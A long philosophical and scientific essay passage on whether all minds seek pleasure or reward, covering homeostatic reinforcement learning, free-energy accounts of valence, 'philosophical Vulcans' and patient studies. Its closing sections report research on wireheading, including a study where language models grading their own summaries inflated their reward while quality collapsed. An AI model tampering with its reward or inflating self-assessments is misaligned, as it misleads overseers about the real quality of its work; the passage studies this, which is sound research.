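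Both premises are weak. Evolution could only modify the bodies and nerve cells it already had, so the fact that animals evolved valence doesn't show that every mind needs it. The claim that minds ultimately care only about valence is close to motivational hedonism, and studies of human choice are evidence against that view even for people.

### Keeping a body within bounds

One argument rests on biology rather than on claims about knowledge or morality. Every living thing has to keep its temperature, water and energy within narrow limits, or it dies. If rewards are whatever brings these quantities back toward their proper levels, then seeking reward is part of staying alive.

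Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into mathematics. Each bodily quantity *h*ᵢ has an ideal level, or setpoint, *s*ᵢ. The animal's drive *D* measures how far its body is from all its setpoints:

*D* = (Σ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|^*n*)^(1/*m*)

The numbers *n* and *m* determine how strongly large deviations count. The reward for eating, drinking or doing anything else is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

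*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

Suppose *n* is 4 and *m* is 2. An animal that is 3 units short of water and has no other needs has a drive of 9, since the square root of 3⁴ is 9. If it drinks one unit, its drive falls to 4, so the reward is 5. A second unit reduces the drive to 1, for a reward of 3, and a third has a reward of 1. A fourth unit takes the animal past its setpoint and has a reward of −1, so satiety follows from the formula. If the animal is also 3 units short of food, the first drink has a reward of only about 2.9, which fits evidence that one strong need makes animals less interested in satisfying another.

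Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to its setpoints over time, provided that it gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor *γ*, a version of the result in separate time steps is:

total discounted reward = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

The animal cannot change its starting drive, *D*₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping later drives low. If *γ* is 0.9, an animal that removes a drive of 9 immediately gets a total of 9, and one that waits a step gets 8.1. Without discounting, *γ* is 1 and the second term disappears. Both animals would then get 9, so neither would have a reason to hurry, even if waiting endangered its life.

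The theory also explains why animals prepare for a need before it arises. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned the same response, because warming up in advance kept them closer to their setpoint. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends the theory to salt, where dopamine responses depend on both the taste and how much the animal needs salt.

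But need reduction doesn't fully explain what animals find rewarding. Thirsty animals in another experiment learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Animals also like saccharin, which contains no calories. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food will reduce the drive, and that saccharin misleads it. To explain why animals overeat very tasty food, they add a term to the reward that doesn't depend on need, and this term looks more like liking than drive reduction.

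Like the earlier learning formulas, this one does not require any feeling. The theory gives a reason for living things to have an evaluating signal that is sensitive to their needs, but it would take further evidence to show that the signal is pleasant.

### Falling surprise and the dark room

Some neuroscientists want to explain perception, learning and action with a single principle, according to which anything that resists falling into disorder must avoid surprising states. Surprise here is a number, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's own model of the world gives to what it senses. A sensation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. Surprise is hard to calculate directly, so the theory uses a related quantity, free energy:

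free energy = surprise + error in the agent's current guess about what is causing its sensations

The error is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. An agent can reduce its free energy by improving its guess or by acting to make its sensations match what it expects.

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the rate at which free energy falls:

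valence = −d*F*/d*t*

Valence is positive when free energy falls, negative when it rises, and neutral when it stays the same, even at a high level. This fits the pleasure of a joke or a magic trick, which is greatest when someone suddenly understands it. Joffily and Coricelli also distinguish emotions by how the rate changes. They call it hope when free energy falls faster and faster, happiness when the fall slows down, fear when free energy rises faster and faster, and unhappiness when the rise slows down.

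One argument is that valence is useful because it signals how quickly an agent should learn. In a simulation, two agents estimated how often a slot machine paid out over 320 plays. The chance of winning was 50% at first, then switched between 90% and 10% every 20 plays, and finally returned to 50%. One agent kept a separate estimate of how changeable the machine was. The other learned faster when its valence was negative and more slowly when it was positive. The second agent adapted much as the first did, although its model was simpler. With the effects of valence and mood turned off, the second agent settled on an estimate of 50% and missed all the changes.

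Keramati and Gutkin connect the two theories by treating drive as surprise. A body temperature of 37 °C is probable for a healthy person, and 41 °C is very improbable. If the probability of each bodily state is proportional to e^(−*D*), a fall in drive is also a fall in surprise. Reward in the drive theory then corresponds to positive valence in the surprise theory. If every agent must keep surprise low to survive, every surviving agent would seem to move toward positive valence.

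An obvious objection is that pleasant events can be surprising and unpleasant ones predictable. A friend who lives far away may turn up at the door, or a pedestrian may see that a bicycle is about to hit them. Joffily and Coricelli answer that the brain has expectations at several levels. The friend's arrival violates an expectation about where the friend is but fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to loved ones. The bicycle's path matches what the pedestrian knows about moving objects but violates an expectation of walking safely. This answer is coherent, but it makes the theory hard to test, since some expectation at some level will usually fit how a person feels. Joffily and Coricelli accept that researchers can test the theory only together with a specific model of what the person expects.

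Theorists also disagree about which quantity valence is. *What is mood?* links positive valence to greater precision in a person's predictions about the results of their actions, and negative valence to a sense of helplessness.

A well-known objection asks why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't find a dark room and stay there. It would predict darkness, see darkness and never be surprised. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, distinguish two replies:

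- Optimistic expectations: a person stubbornly expects to be well fed and to keep learning new things. Hunger and monotony in the dark room would violate these expectations, so the person leaves.
- Preferences: the agent compares possible courses of action by how much uncertainty each would remove and how likely it is to lead to outcomes the agent prefers.

The philosopher Colin Klein found a problem with the first reply. If a thirsty woman expects to drink water, that expectation has to resist change, or she could just stop expecting to drink. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she has to drop the expectation at once. With expectations alone, she would need a huge number of exceptions to cover every situation she might face. A simpler explanation is that she desires the water, and that this desire changes when she learns the water is bad. According to Junker and colleagues,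 the second reply can explain such cases, but only by bringing back states that work like desires, so the theory no longer explains everything in terms of prediction.

This matters for the general claim because either kind of agent could want almost anything. Joffily and Coricelli imagine a rabbit that expects to visit foxes. Such a rabbit would not live long, but an agent that expected or preferred a world full of titanium cubes could do very well. Its free energy would fall as the cubes piled up, so it would have positive valence by Joffily and Coricelli's definition, but its goal would still be to make more cubes. In their theory, an agent doesn't have to represent its own valence, so it doesn't have to aim at it.

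### Agents with nothing to regulate

Chess engines have no body temperature or blood sugar to regulate. Someone else supplies their electricity, and their owners can pause or copy them without harm. If pleasure-seeking comes from regulating a body, the argument doesn't seem to apply to such agents.

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) accepts a version of this conclusion. Ordinary computers suppress random fluctuations in their parts so that the same program runs exactly the same way on any machine. Living things use those fluctuations, and their knowledge cannot be separated from their bodies. Kiefer argues that real desire depends on this "mortal" kind of computation, in which the software dies with the hardware. An artificial agent that computed this way could have real desires, but a digital simulation of an agent could not, however intelligently it behaved.

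If Kiefer is right, the self-maintenance argument applies to living things and perhaps to some unusual machines, but not to every agent that can plan, unless we define "agent" to exclude the rest.

A defender could instead say that every lasting system has something to regulate, such as the charge in a battery or the temperature of a processor. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the theory to artificial agents whose environment includes the workings of a body. But on this broader reading, regulation is no longer a sign of pleasure, because a refrigerator also regulates its temperature.

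A planner could also look after itself without any reward for doing so. The cube-maker would cool its processors because it couldn't make cubes if they overheated and broke. If it ran out of other titanium, it might melt down its own machinery to make the last few cubes, because it values survival only as a means to making more of them. An animal that evolved to stay alive would normally resist destroying itself in this way.

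### Pleasure as symmetry

Michael Johnson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute, assumes that a mathematical object could represent everything about a given experience, and proposes that the experience is more pleasant the more symmetrical this object is. A symmetry is a change that leaves something looking the same. A square has eight symmetries, counting a full turn, because it can be turned or flipped in eight such ways, while an oblong has four.

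In *Why we seek out pleasure*, Johnson (2017) uses this proposal to explain the drift toward pleasure. Brains tend to move toward more symmetrical states through actions such as eating, making plans or listening to music. Evolution and experience have tuned them so that what increases symmetry is mostly good for survival. On this account, pleasure-seeking is how this self-regulation feels. Boredom keeps the brain from settling into a perfectly symmetrical state, in which it would do nothing useful.

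If pleasure were a physical property that brains naturally move toward, other complex systems might move toward it too. But Johnson admits that using this tendency seems to be a particularly good way to build an intelligent system, not the only way.

The researcher Carl Shulman challenged Johnson's theory in an online discussion of *Principia Qualia*, the longer work that presents it. He imagined a reinforcement learner in a simulated world that could smile, seek rewards, avoid injuries, favour an injured limb and take painkillers. Shulman argued that, however Johnson chose to measure the agent's symmetry, a programmer could make the agent seek more symmetrical states, less symmetrical states or neither. He added that reversing its rewards and punishments would not reliably reverse its symmetry, and that the programmer could change its symmetry a great deal without a matching change in its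 behaviour. He asked whether the theory implied that such agents would be extraordinarily hard to build, or that their feelings would not match their behaviour.

Johnson replied that the theory concerns the symmetry of the object that represents an experience, not the symmetry of a brain network. Johnson also insisted that an agent that seeks suffering could not evolve without extraordinary effort, and that building one from scratch would be far harder than building a normal agent. But Johnson conceded that behaviour and valence have no direct causal link. Evolution usually ties them closely together, though they could be separated, just as intelligence and goals can.

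With this concession, Johnson gives up the claim that every possible mind would seek pleasure. If symmetry doesn't directly cause behaviour, then people pursue pleasant things because of how their brains are tuned, and a different agent could be tuned differently. Johnson can still claim that pleasure-seeking agents are much easier to produce than others. That could be true, but there is little evidence for it.

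The claim that an agent that seeks suffering would be difficult to build is also hard to test. Johnson thinks that a reinforcement learner on an ordinary computer would probably have only small fragments of experience, so we would learn little about suffering by making it seek less symmetrical states. Testing the theory on people would require working out which mathematical object represents their experience, and there is no agreed method for doing that. Johnson judges that integrated information theory, the best-known mathematical theory of consciousness, solves only four or five of the eight problems such a method would have to solve.

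In a reply to Astra, Johnson makes a different case for convergence. If valence is objectively real, it is a natural focal point, something separate agents could settle on without agreeing in advance. Johnson therefore thinks an arbitrary superintelligence would be much more likely to promote positive experiences than paperclips. A focal point can help agents coordinate if they care about agreeing, but it gives the cube-maker no reason to abandon cubes. Johnson also expects agents that connect experience with computation to compete for resources with agents that connect it with physical matter, so even agents that cared about experience might not settle on the same goal.

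### Minds that evaluate

A claim about evaluation alone needs much less support than a claim about pleasure. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) argues that minds represent how things are and also constantly rate them as better or worse, using these ratings to select what to look at, remember, think about and do. This process, which Haas calls valuation, usually happens automatically, below the level of a person's reasons or intentions.

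Some of the best evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which an experimenter shows a different image to each eye. People see one image for a few seconds, then the other, rather than a blend of the two. If one image has been associated with a reward, people tend to see it first or for longer, and if one has been associated with punishment, they tend to see the other. Reward also affects what people pay attention to and how well they remember to carry out plans. People with Parkinson's disease, which damages the brain's reward system, often have trouble remembering to do what they intended, though some studies have not found this.

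The claim also covers things that have value only because they lead to a reward, as in temporal-difference learning. In Haas's example, someone who wants coffee assigns value to grinding the beans, even if they don't enjoy the grinding.

Haas defends only the claim that valuation is very common in minds like ours, and rejects two stronger claims. The first is that valuation guides every selection a mind makes. A single counterexample would refute this, and Haas expects some abilities not to depend on valuation because evolved minds are messy. The second is that perception and thought are possible only because of valuation. Haas worries that no evidence could count against this, because a determined theorist can describe any behaviour as an attempt to maximise reward.

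In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver and colleagues proposed that maximising reward could produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. They did not guarantee that a learner would acquire these abilities in a reasonable time, and they expected the result to depend on the learner's environment and design. Even if they are right, there could be other routes to intelligence. For example, a planner that has never received a reward might become just as capable.

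Haas's reasons for expecting valuation apply beyond animals, since any agent with limited time needs quick evaluations. An evaluating signal is therefore more likely to be general than any other part of pleasure-seeking. But Haas takes no position on where the brain's rewards come from. They may come from evolved mechanisms that turn sensations into feelings of pleasure, but for goals such as getting married, the brain may just calculate how far away the goal is, which a cube-maker could also do.

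Valuation can also work without anyone aiming at a reward. In the binocular rivalry experiments, the visual system favours the rewarded image without people deciding which one to see, and whether or not they enjoy looking at it.

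## Conscious minds with little or no pleasure

A planner such as the cube-maker may have no experiences at all. Conscious agents could be different, because being conscious might itself involve feeling some things as better than others. Philosophers have tested this idea by imagining conscious beings that feel neither pleasure nor displeasure. Nobody has found such a person, but some people with brain damage or mental illness have lost part of their capacity for these feelings.

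### Philosophical Vulcans

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes beings he calls philosophical Vulcans, after the aliens in *Star Trek*. A philosophical Vulcan consciously sees, thinks and acts, but nothing it experiences feels good or bad, whereas the aliens on television have feelings and learn to control them. It would not eat fine food for enjoyment or get angry when a plan failed. It might still try to advance science, help those around it or further its own career, because it judges these goals to be important.

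Suppose a Vulcan chemist is working on a vaccine. The chemist judges that preventing disease is important, believes that one more experiment would help, and runs it. If the result is bad, the chemist feels no disappointment but knows there is still no vaccine and plans another attempt.

Chalmers uses Vulcans mainly to argue that a being can matter morally without being able to feel pleasure or pain. The philosopher Declan Smithies denies this in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. But much of their disagreement is about whether a Vulcan could really want anything.

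A Vulcan would lack more than bodily pleasure and pain, which is easy to overlook. Smithies gives the example of an injured motorcyclist whose anaesthetic has removed all bodily sensation, but who is still pleased to have survived. A Vulcan could not feel even that pleasure, or the pleasant or unpleasant side of hope, fear and longing.

Some philosophers may object that such a being is impossible because every conscious state feels at least slightly good or bad. Chalmers replies that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral. Reading a number plate, for example, is usually neither pleasant nor unpleasant. He adds that standard scientific models of feeling include a neutral point between positive and negative.

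This reply is incomplete. A person in a neutral state is in the middle of a scale of good and bad feelings, whereas a Vulcan has no such scale. Human thinking also tends to involve feelings of effort, interest or ease that people hardly notice. But even if all human experience has some valence, it would not follow that all possible experience does. Smithies, who rejects most of what Chalmers says about Vulcans, finds nothing incoherent in the definition of a Vulcan.

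### Whether a Vulcan could want anything

Immanuel Kant doubted that a being like a Vulcan would do anything. In a passage that Chalmers cites, Kant imagines rational beings who feel no pleasure or displeasure and concludes that, however much they knew, "everything would be the same to them". David Hume similarly held that motivation requires "passions", though he allowed that some passions are calm.

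Chalmers answers that people do many mundane things without any feeling about them, and that neuroscientists have found separate brain systems for wanting and liking. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the rats that kept returning to the electrified rod could still feel pleasure and pain. An artificially strong attraction to the rod drew them back, which is very different from calmly judging that a goal is important. The experiments don't show that an animal with no feelings at all would pursue anything.

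Planning systems better support Chalmers's view. A chess engine can rank outcomes and choose an action without needing a feeling. If such a system also had conscious sight and thought, it is hard to see why it would stop acting.

Smithies accepts that Vulcans could act just as people do, but denies that they would have desires. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, gets no pleasure from turning radios on, and isn't bothered by silence. He just has a disposition to turn them on. Quinn thought this disposition might explain the man's behaviour but gave him no reason for it.

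Smithies argues in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that wanting something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it, so the radio man doesn't really want radios to be on. He feels no pleasure at the thought, and on Smithies's theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it. The theory differs from motivational hedonism because parents who enjoy the thought of their children doing well can still act for the children's sake, as Ana did for her friend in hospital. A Vulcan would feel no such pleasure, so on this theory it would have no desires and no reasons to act.

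Quinn instead thought the radio man lacks the thought that turning on radios leads to something good. A Vulcan can have thoughts like that, but Smithies objects that they cannot be the source of justification. If the chemist has no grounds for believing that vaccines are important, the belief justifies nothing. If the chemist does have grounds, the justification comes from them, and the belief only transmits it. Pleasure in an idea needs no further grounds, so it can end the chain of reasons.

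Chalmers points out that the same argument would cast doubt on mathematics. Mathematical beliefs also need grounds, and philosophers have proposed several, such as intuition or the way beliefs support one another. Any of these might also ground beliefs about value. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, adds that Smithies has elsewhere defended the view that believing something is itself some evidence that it is true. Mogensen thinks either a feeling or a judgement of value can make an action reasonable.

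Mogensen's own example is Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, is good at judging what is worthwhile, and acts on her judgements without any emotion. Followers of Hume might call this impossible because they think every action needs a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it. Mogensen replies that a single mental state could be both a judgement of value and a desire. In addition, leading defenders of the Humean theory either define desire without mentioning feelings or limit their claims to humans.

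Even if value judgements aren't ordinary beliefs, as some philosophers argue, they don't have to be feelings. According to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, to judge an action rational is to accept a norm that permits it, which means tending to follow the norm and being ready to defend it in discussion. An agent could do both without feeling anything.

The philosopher Luke Roelofs takes a middle position. He focuses on conscious states that motivate by making an action seem called for to whoever has them, and he leaves open whether only pleasant and unpleasant states can do this. If others can, the Vulcan chemist might see running the experiment as the thing to do without finding it attractive in the way a warm bath is. That state would be more than the radio man's blind urge but less than pleasure. Smithies thinks no such intermediate state is possible.

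A mind may also feel pleasure without pursuing it. Galen Strawson imagined "Weather Watchers", creatures that care about the weather and have feelings about it but have no disposition to act. If they are possible, a mind can want sunshine and enjoy it when it comes without ever seeking it.

The dispute over the radio man is about when an action makes sense and what we should call a desire. Smithies and Chalmers still agree that a conscious being could pursue goals without pleasure. If they are right, a being can be conscious without seeking pleasure, although the case for this rests on what people can coherently imagine.

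### Whether thought needs feeling

A more radical objection is that a Vulcan could not even think. To judge that vaccines are important, it needs thoughts about vaccines. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. Anderson (2017), in *The Role of Valence in Intentionality*, explores the possibility that only a creature with valenced experience can have intentionality.

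The idea develops a remark by the philosopher William Robinson about an imaginary robot called Frp. When someone asks Frp to collect a prescription, it finds a map, takes the right buses, pays at the pharmacy and brings the medicine back. Robinson observed that if Frp has no sensations or feelings, none of this has any point for Frp. Anderson applies the remark to beliefs. If it doesn't matter to Frp whether its beliefs are true, perhaps they are only states of a mechanism, and nobody is there to believe anything. Robinson did not go that far. He thought Frp's words had real meaning because of how they connected Frp to the pharmacy and the prescription.

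Frp has no experiences, so it cannot show whether thought requires valence in particular. Anderson therefore imagines a creature called an Aval, which is conscious of what it sees and believes but has no feelings about any of it. Some Avals sit wherever people put them. Others move around, but only because of control mechanisms they don't experience. When such an Aval "fears" a fire, it keeps away from it but feels nothing. Avals are more limited than Vulcans, whose conscious judgements guide their actions.

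Critics would say that an Aval obviously has thoughts, because it is contradictory to say that it is conscious of what "the bridge is closed" means but doesn't understand the sentence. Anderson admits that this may be right. He also describes the opposite creature, Algedon, which feels joy and disgust in response to information in its computer-like brain but is never conscious of what the information means. He tentatively concludes that consciousness of meaning and valenced experience may each be enough for real thoughts, in which case neither is necessary.

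The critics have the better argument. Understanding a sentence is different from caring whether it is true, and people understand plenty of sentences they don't care about. True beliefs would also be of practical use to the Vulcan chemist, because false ones would ruin its experiments.

A weaker version of the idea is more plausible. Words such as "gardening" may get part of their meaning from the feelings that lead people to garden, so a creature without those feelings might not fully understand those words. That would limit what a Vulcan could think about, but the Vulcan could still understand enough chemistry to want a vaccine.

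### Pain that people do not mind

No known human is a Vulcan, David Chalmers's term for a conscious being with no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. He describes one person who comes about halfway, a Scottish woman named Jo Cameron, who cannot feel physical pain and has little or no experience of suffering, fear, anxiety or sadness. She has held a job and raised a family, though she has sometimes burned herself without noticing until she smelled it. Her life suggests that people can do without most unpleasant feelings, but she has plenty of pleasant ones.

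People with pain asymbolia feel pain and recognise it as pain but don't mind it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the condition in Vienna in 1928. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported six patients who had it after brain damage that included the insula. Their basic sensation was intact, but they did not pull away or show normal distress when the researchers hurt them.

Asymbolia suggests that a sensation can keep its location and intensity but no longer motivate a person. It is less clear what the patients have lost. They also failed to react to threatening gestures, which don't hurt, and most of them ignored spoken threats. The philosopher Colin Klein argues that they no longer care about the safety of their bodies. On this view, their pain may be much like anyone else's, but it concerns something they no longer care about.

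Either way, the loss concerns only bodily harm. Patients with asymbolia can still pursue and enjoy other things, so the condition doesn't show how a person would act without any valenced experience.

### Anhedonia

Anhedonia, a loss of pleasure or interest, is one of the main symptoms of depression. Psychiatrists traditionally treated it as an inability to enjoy things, but it can also be a failure to look forward to them or make an effort to get them. Someone may stop seeing friends because the visits are no longer fun, or because they expect no fun even though they would enjoy a visit if they went.

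Laboratory studies suggest that the second problem is often the larger one. In several, people with depression rated sugar solutions about as pleasant as other people did. Michael Treadway and colleagues measured effort with a game in which players repeatedly choose between an easy task and a hard one. The easy task is to press a button 30 times in 7 seconds with the index finger, for a chance at a dollar. The hard task is to press it 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of the weaker hand, for a chance at up to about four dollars. In a 2012 study, people with depression chose the hard task less often than healthy people did.

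This resembles the behavior of rats that lost their dopamine and still liked sugar but would not go and get it. But the comparison is loose. Enjoying something as simple as sugar doesn't show that someone can still enjoy music or company. Depression also makes people tired, so the players may have wanted the money as much as anyone but found the button-pressing harder.

Anhedonia is good evidence that people do less when they anticipate less pleasure. But as Smithies points out, depression reduces the capacity for pleasure without removing it. People with anhedonia also often feel very bad, which a Vulcan never does. These unpleasant feelings may partly explain their inactivity.

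### Auto-activation deficit

The most striking loss of motivation follows damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that include the striatum. People with auto-activation deficit are awake and conscious but do almost nothing unless prompted. According to *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring*, they may stay in the same place all day without speaking. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* reports that they describe their minds as empty and that outside stimulation temporarily restores their activity. Some patients have no other impairment of thinking.

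One patient was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work as early as three in the morning. His family and colleagues were struck by how little he now did, but he had no complaints.

Other brain injuries can produce a similar gap between knowing and doing. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* reports that people who have lost their drive often talk about their plans and know what they want to do, but cannot get started. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes a man known as DN, who shaved and changed his clothes only when his wife told him to. When she was out, he usually left the cooking to his ten-year-old son.

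Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested whether such patients fail to turn expected rewards into effort. In *Disconnecting force from money*, they compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit with 13 people with Parkinson's disease. In one task, the researchers told participants how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, a harder squeeze won a larger share of a varying sum of money. The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions about as well as the comparison group. But when working for money, they squeezed no harder for large sums than for small ones, even though they sweated slightly more when more money was at stake.

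The sweating suggests that the patients' brains still registered what the money was worth. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* outlines a theory that fits this result, in which the damage leaves emotional reactions intact but weakens the link between a reward and the behaviour that would obtain it. If so, these patients are closer to Weather Watchers than to Vulcans, because they have feelings about what might happen but don't act on them.

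Other descriptions do not fit this theory. According to *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring*, patients usually have flattened emotions and anhedonia, and their reactions to emotional situations are weak and brief. Sweating also measures arousal rather than pleasure. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a very rare case of a profoundly apathetic patient who was insensitive to reward in eye-movement tests. Dopamine treatment reversed this, but that doesn't settle the question either, because dopamine has more to do with pursuit than with enjoyment.

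Whichever description is right, the patients show that a human being can be conscious and understand the world but hardly pursue anything. They also show that an instruction can produce skilled action when the prospect of a reward does not. Vulcans would have to act in something like this way, but on their own judgements instead of another person's instructions. Many of the patients could presumably say that washing or eating is important, but that judgement alone rarely gets them to do it.

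### Damasio's patients

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the brain, behind the forehead. The best known is a man he calls Elliot, who had surgery for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, and could describe sensible solutions to social problems. But he could not keep a job, lost his savings in bad business ventures, and spent hours on trivial decisions such as how to sort documents. He talked about these events calmly, and told Damasio he no longer felt moved by things that had once affected him strongly.

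Damasio concluded that good decisions depend on what he called somatic markers. When someone considers an option that has turned out badly before, a change in the body, or the brain's imitation of one, gives them a bad feeling about it. Such feelings quickly rule out most options, so people only have to reason about the few that are left, whereas Elliot had to reason about all of them.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the theory with a gambling task in which players choose 100 cards from four decks. In two decks, every card wins $100, but occasional penalties produce a net loss of $250 for every ten cards. In the other two, every card wins only $50, but the penalties are smaller, leaving a net gain of $250 for every ten cards. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks. They also began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was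 wrong with it. Patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat in advance and kept choosing the bad decks, some even after working out that those decks were worse.

Later research has weakened this evidence in several ways:

- Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions in 2004. Those who chose well usually already knew which decks were better, so they didn't need an unconscious bodily signal to guide them.
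- In the same year, H. C. Heims and colleagues tested people whose nervous systems could no longer produce normal bodily reactions such as sweating. They did about as well as healthy people.
- Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks start with several wins, so players have to overcome a good first impression. In 2005 they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy players.

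The last result suggests that the patients struggled with the task because they had trouble changing their minds about what had been rewarding, not because they were deciding without feelings. The other two results count mainly against the role Damasio gives to the body, since people can have a bad feeling about a deck without sweating, and can know that a deck is bad while also having a bad feeling about it.

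There is also evidence from outside the gambling task. In 2007 Fellows and Farah asked people to choose between pairs of foods, colours and famous people. Patients with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves more often than others, for example by preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A. They were not more inconsistent on a comparable perceptual task. The damage seems to impair the ability to rank options by preference. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* draws a similar distinction between being unable to work out what things are worth, which can follow ventromedial damage, and being unable to act on that worth, as in auto-activation deficit.

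If ventromedial damage disrupts the ability to rank options, Elliot's bad decisions don't show that a person needs feelings to choose well. He may have lost both his feelings and his stable preferences because the same region supports both. A Vulcan lacks feelings but still has stable preferences, so it can rank a vaccine above a tidy desk as reliably as anyone.

### From damaged brains to other designs

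Human action seems to depend heavily on affect. People who expect less pleasure make less effort, people who don't mind pain fail to protect themselves, and one man calmly discussed how he was ruining his life but continued to do so. These findings come from different kinds of patients and different methods, so they are unlikely to all be mistaken.

These cases are much weaker evidence about minds in general. A pigeon that loses its flight feathers cannot fly, but bats fly without feathers because their wings are built differently. Similarly, the human brain evolved with feelings that help it rank options and start actions. When an injury removes some of those feelings, the rest of the brain still depends on them and has no ready substitute. An agent that never had feelings could rank options and act on the ranking in some other way.

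Brain damage is also an imprecise way to remove a feeling. A stroke in the basal ganglia may destroy circuits for starting movements along with circuits for reward, so an apparent effect of losing a feeling may come from the other damage. A clean test would remove all valence from a person and leave their memory, preferences and control of action intact. No known injury does that, and it may not be possible in a human brain, because the same circuits often serve several of these functions.

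## Whether trained AI systems seek pleasure or reward

Brain damage can only take feelings away from a mind that evolved with them. Engineers can build agents that learn from reward without starting from an animal's brain at all. They supply a reward signal, and a training program uses it to adjust the agent, much as in the crow's learning loop. People often say that such an agent "wants" reward, which runs together three claims:

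- Reward shaped the agent. Training strengthened the behaviour that earned it.
- The agent represents reward. Something inside it stands for the reward, or for the process that assigns it.
- The agent aims at reward. It would drop its task if it could get the reward some other way.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a cleaning robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Reward has shaped the robot even if the robot doesn't know the button exists. The robot represents reward if it has learned that tidying leads the trainer to press the button. It aims at reward if, left alone with the button, it stops tidying and presses it, though even then it might feel nothing.

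### Why reward is not automatically the target

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that training with reward does not by itself produce an agent that aims at reward. What a reward does is strengthen the computations that led up to it. For the cleaning robot, the argument goes like this:

1. The robot sees a can. Some of its computations recognise the can as rubbish and guide the arm to the bin.
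2. The trainer presses the button.
3. The training program strengthens those computations, which concern cans and bins.
4. After many repetitions, the robot reliably steers toward a tidy room.
5. It later works out what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press buttons and less likely to tidy, so a robot that steers toward a tidy room leaves the button alone.

The cube-maker turned down happiness for the same reason.

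Training an agent for high reward doesn't necessarily make it aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for aiming at anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is also the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects earns exactly as much as one that aims at reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet most people don't treat descendants as the point of everything they do.

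Turner allows exceptions, such as someone who buys a pizza while thinking about how good it will feel. Eating the pizza strengthens that thought, and the person may come to care more about the feeling. Turner also suspects that if most people had to choose between a pizza and the pleasure of eating it, they would choose the pleasure.

Language models may be another exception, because they learn to predict text before any reinforcement learning begins, and that text includes a great deal about AI and reward. Turner later conceded that such a model may already have thoughts about reward, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. The model may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward, and behave accordingly.

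### When seizing the signal pays

Wireheading means obtaining the reward signal directly, without the events that normally produce it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that it is the best policy for an agent under three assumptions:

- Some action tampers with the measurement and always yields the maximum reward of 1.
- Honest work yields at most *r*, which is less than 1.
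- The tampering action is always available.

An agent that tampers at every step collects a reward of 1 each time, for a total of 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1 / (1 − *γ*), where *γ* discounts later rewards. If *γ* is 0.9, the total is 10. Suppose honest work yields at most 0.8 per step. An agent that always works honestly then gets at most 8, and one that works honestly for one step and then tampers forever gets at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. Each honest step yields at least 0.2 less than tampering, so an agent that maximizes total reward should never take one.

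The proof is sound, but it concerns an agent that maximises the reward it observes. Turner's argument is about whether training produces such an agent, so the two are compatible. A planner that ranks outcomes by the number of cubes in the world would ignore a tampering action that only changed its count of them.

Africa and Ting also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In some runs, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In others, the models graded their own answers, and the grade either had no effect or became the reward. When Llama was rewarded according to its own grades for its summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality of the summaries stayed around 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading.

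Some of the generous grading was ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, grades exceeded quality by about 0.55 even when they did not affect the reward, and by about 0.92 when they set it. Models could also inflate their grades without abandoning the task, since Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right.

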